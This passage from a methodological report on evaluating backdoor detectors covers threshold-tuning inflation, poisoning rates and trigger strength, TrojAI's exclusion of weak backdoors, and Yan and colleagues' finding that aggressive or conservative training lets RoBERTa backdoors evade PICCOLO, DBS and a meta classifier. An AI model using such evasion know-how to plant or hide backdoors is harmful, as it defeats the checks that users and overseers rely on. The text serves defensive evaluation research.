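With random scores, all C(20, 10) = 184,756 ways of arranging the two kinds of model are equally likely, where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 places out of 20. The next step is to count the arrangements in which S reaches at least m. Take such an arrangement and, after the point where S first equals m, swap every backdoored model for a clean one and vice versa. S now ends at 2m instead of 0, so the new list has 10 + m backdoored models. The swap is reversible, which means that exactly C(20, 10 + m) arrangements reach m. Adding up these probabilities for m = 1 to 10 gives the average of M:

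[C(20, 11) + C(20, 12) + … + C(20, 20)] / C(20, 10) = 431,910 / 184,756 = 2.34

The expected accuracy is therefore (10 + 2.34) / 20, or 61.7%.

When a detector's scores are random, an evaluator who picks the best threshold on the test models, and may also choose to flag low scores instead of high ones, gets an average accuracy of 67.2%. An evaluator who tries ten versions of the detector, each with independent random scores, and reports the best gets about 74%, even when only high scores can be flagged. The effect shrinks as the number of test models grows. With 100 clean and 100 backdoored models, picking the threshold alone yields an average of only 54.2%.

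Choosing the threshold on separate models removes the advantage of tuning it on the test models, as does fixing the FPR on separate clean models and reporting the TPR. But few evaluators have enough models to do this. If 10 of 20 models are used to choose the threshold, accuracy on the other 10 has a standard error of about 16 percentage points when the true accuracy is 50%. The AUROC needs no threshold, but reporting only the best of several detector versions still inflates it. On all 20 models, the best of ten random detectors would have an AUROC of around 0.70.

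### Which backdoors get into the test

The share of training data that an evaluator poisons can also make a defense look stronger, because some defenses work better at low poisoning rates and others at high ones. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, Spectral Signatures, which removes outlying training images, left an average ASR of 41% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned and 95% when 20% was. ABL, which looks for images that the model learns unusually early, has more trouble at low rates. In Guo and colleagues' tests, ABL and Progressive Isolation of Poisoned Data, which builds on it, both missed nearly all the patch-triggered CIFAR-10 images when the rate was 0.3%. Testing at several rates keeps an evaluator from choosing only the one that favors the defense. The results should include the ASR without a defense at every rate, because a lower rate may produce a weaker attack. Abad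 and colleagues note that many papers omit this baseline.

Trigger strength also matters. Wei and colleagues used 20% opacity for the Blended overlay, whereas the paper that introduced FT-SAM used 10%. They say this is why their FT-SAM results differ from the original ones.

Some test sets exclude weak backdoors. TrojAI's April 2024 round for language models admitted a backdoored model only if its MMLU score was above 38% and every trigger in it had an ASR above 95%. Such a rule is reasonable because a model whose backdoor barely works is hard to label. But an attacker who can present the trigger many times, or to many users' systems, may be satisfied with a much lower ASR.

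TrojAI's researchers ran detectors on models that NIST had trained for the program but left out because their backdoors were too weak. For the April 2024 round, they found 12 with a sufficient MMLU score and no trigger above 95%. They tested each team's best detector and reported the results for four that had an AUROC of 1.0 on the official test set. Performance on the weaker backdoors varied widely and, in the worst case, was close to random guessing.

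This is good evidence that a perfect score on strong backdoors need not carry over to weaker ones, but it is a poor measure of how much scores drop. All four detectors started with a perfect AUROC, so any change had to be a decline. With 12 backdoored and 12 clean models, an AUROC of 0.5 also has a margin of error of about ±0.24. The weaker backdoors were failed attempts at strong ones, and an attacker who deliberately built a weak backdoor might produce something different.

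An earlier TrojAI round on question answering gave a more reassuring result. Its official rule required an F1 score above 0.75 on triggered inputs, where F1 measures how closely an answer matches the attacker's. Most rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The researchers ran every detector submitted by March 2024, and the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05. Detectors with a high AUROC on strong backdoors did not consistently lose more than the others, which suggests that the teams had not overfitted to strong backdoors in that round.

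Evaluators can report AUROC separately for several ranges of ASR. TrojAI already had the rejected models, so the extra work was mostly running the detectors. Other evaluators would have to train weak backdoors on purpose. Splitting the test set also makes each estimate less precise.

### How intensely the attacker trains

A limit on the ASR does not specify how the attacker trained the model. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied the training method. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model that they trained to classify film reviews or hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. The learning rate in the table controls how far each update moves the weights.

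| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stopped | Average ASR, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | At an ASR of 70% | 75% to 98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes over the data | 75% to 100% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | At an ASR of 70% | 74% to 91% |

Clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% throughout, so a user checking accuracy would have noticed nothing. Yan and colleagues tested two detectors that search for a trigger, PICCOLO and DBS, and a "meta classifier" trained on simple weight statistics from 100 other models. On 140 models from an earlier TrojAI round, PICCOLO had caught 81% of the backdoored models, and DBS and the meta classifier had each caught 69%.

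Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of 18 comparisons (two datasets, three triggers and three detectors). If each comparison were a coin toss, 12 or more out of 18 would occur about 12% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The largest drops are more convincing. In one case, the meta classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. The count may also understate the problem, because PICCOLO caught almost none of the moderately trained film-review models, so its detection rate had little room to fall.

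Aggressive training mostly defeated DBS and the meta classifier. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model learns to respond only to the exact trigger, so nothing indicates whether a search that starts elsewhere is getting closer. The weights also move far from those of the models used to train the meta classifier. Conservative training worked better against PICCOLO. The loss is low when the model confidently predicts the target. In the case they examined, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 after conservative training and 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector could find the right trigger and still not recognize it. However, a loss of 5.0 is surprisingly high for a trigger that worked at least 74% of the time, so this explanation may be incomplete.

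TrojAI's 95% rule would have allowed the aggressively trained backdoors, since five of their six groups had an average ASR of 100%. It would have excluded most of the moderately trained ones, which were often easier to detect. A backdoor's strength is therefore separate from how hard it is to detect, and a test set needs variety in both.

The experiment did not include clean models trained at the three intensities, so it gives no FPRs for them. It also used each detector's own threshold, and some detectors might still have ranked these backdoored models above comparable clean ones. In a sensitivity analysis, TrojAI's researchers found that many of their program's detectors performed well despite changes in architecture and source data but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate and the number of training passes. This supports the general finding but does not repeat the experiment, and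 neither study establishes how large the effect is for today's much larger language models.

An evaluator can remove the advantage of default training by training both clean and backdoored models at several intensities and reporting results for each intensity separately. Using three intensities triples the number of models, and the aggressive ones take especially long to train because they require 200 passes over the data. Yan and colleagues also suggest adding such models to a detector's training set. An evaluator who does this should leave at least one intensity out of that set, or the test will again cover only kinds of training that the set already includes.
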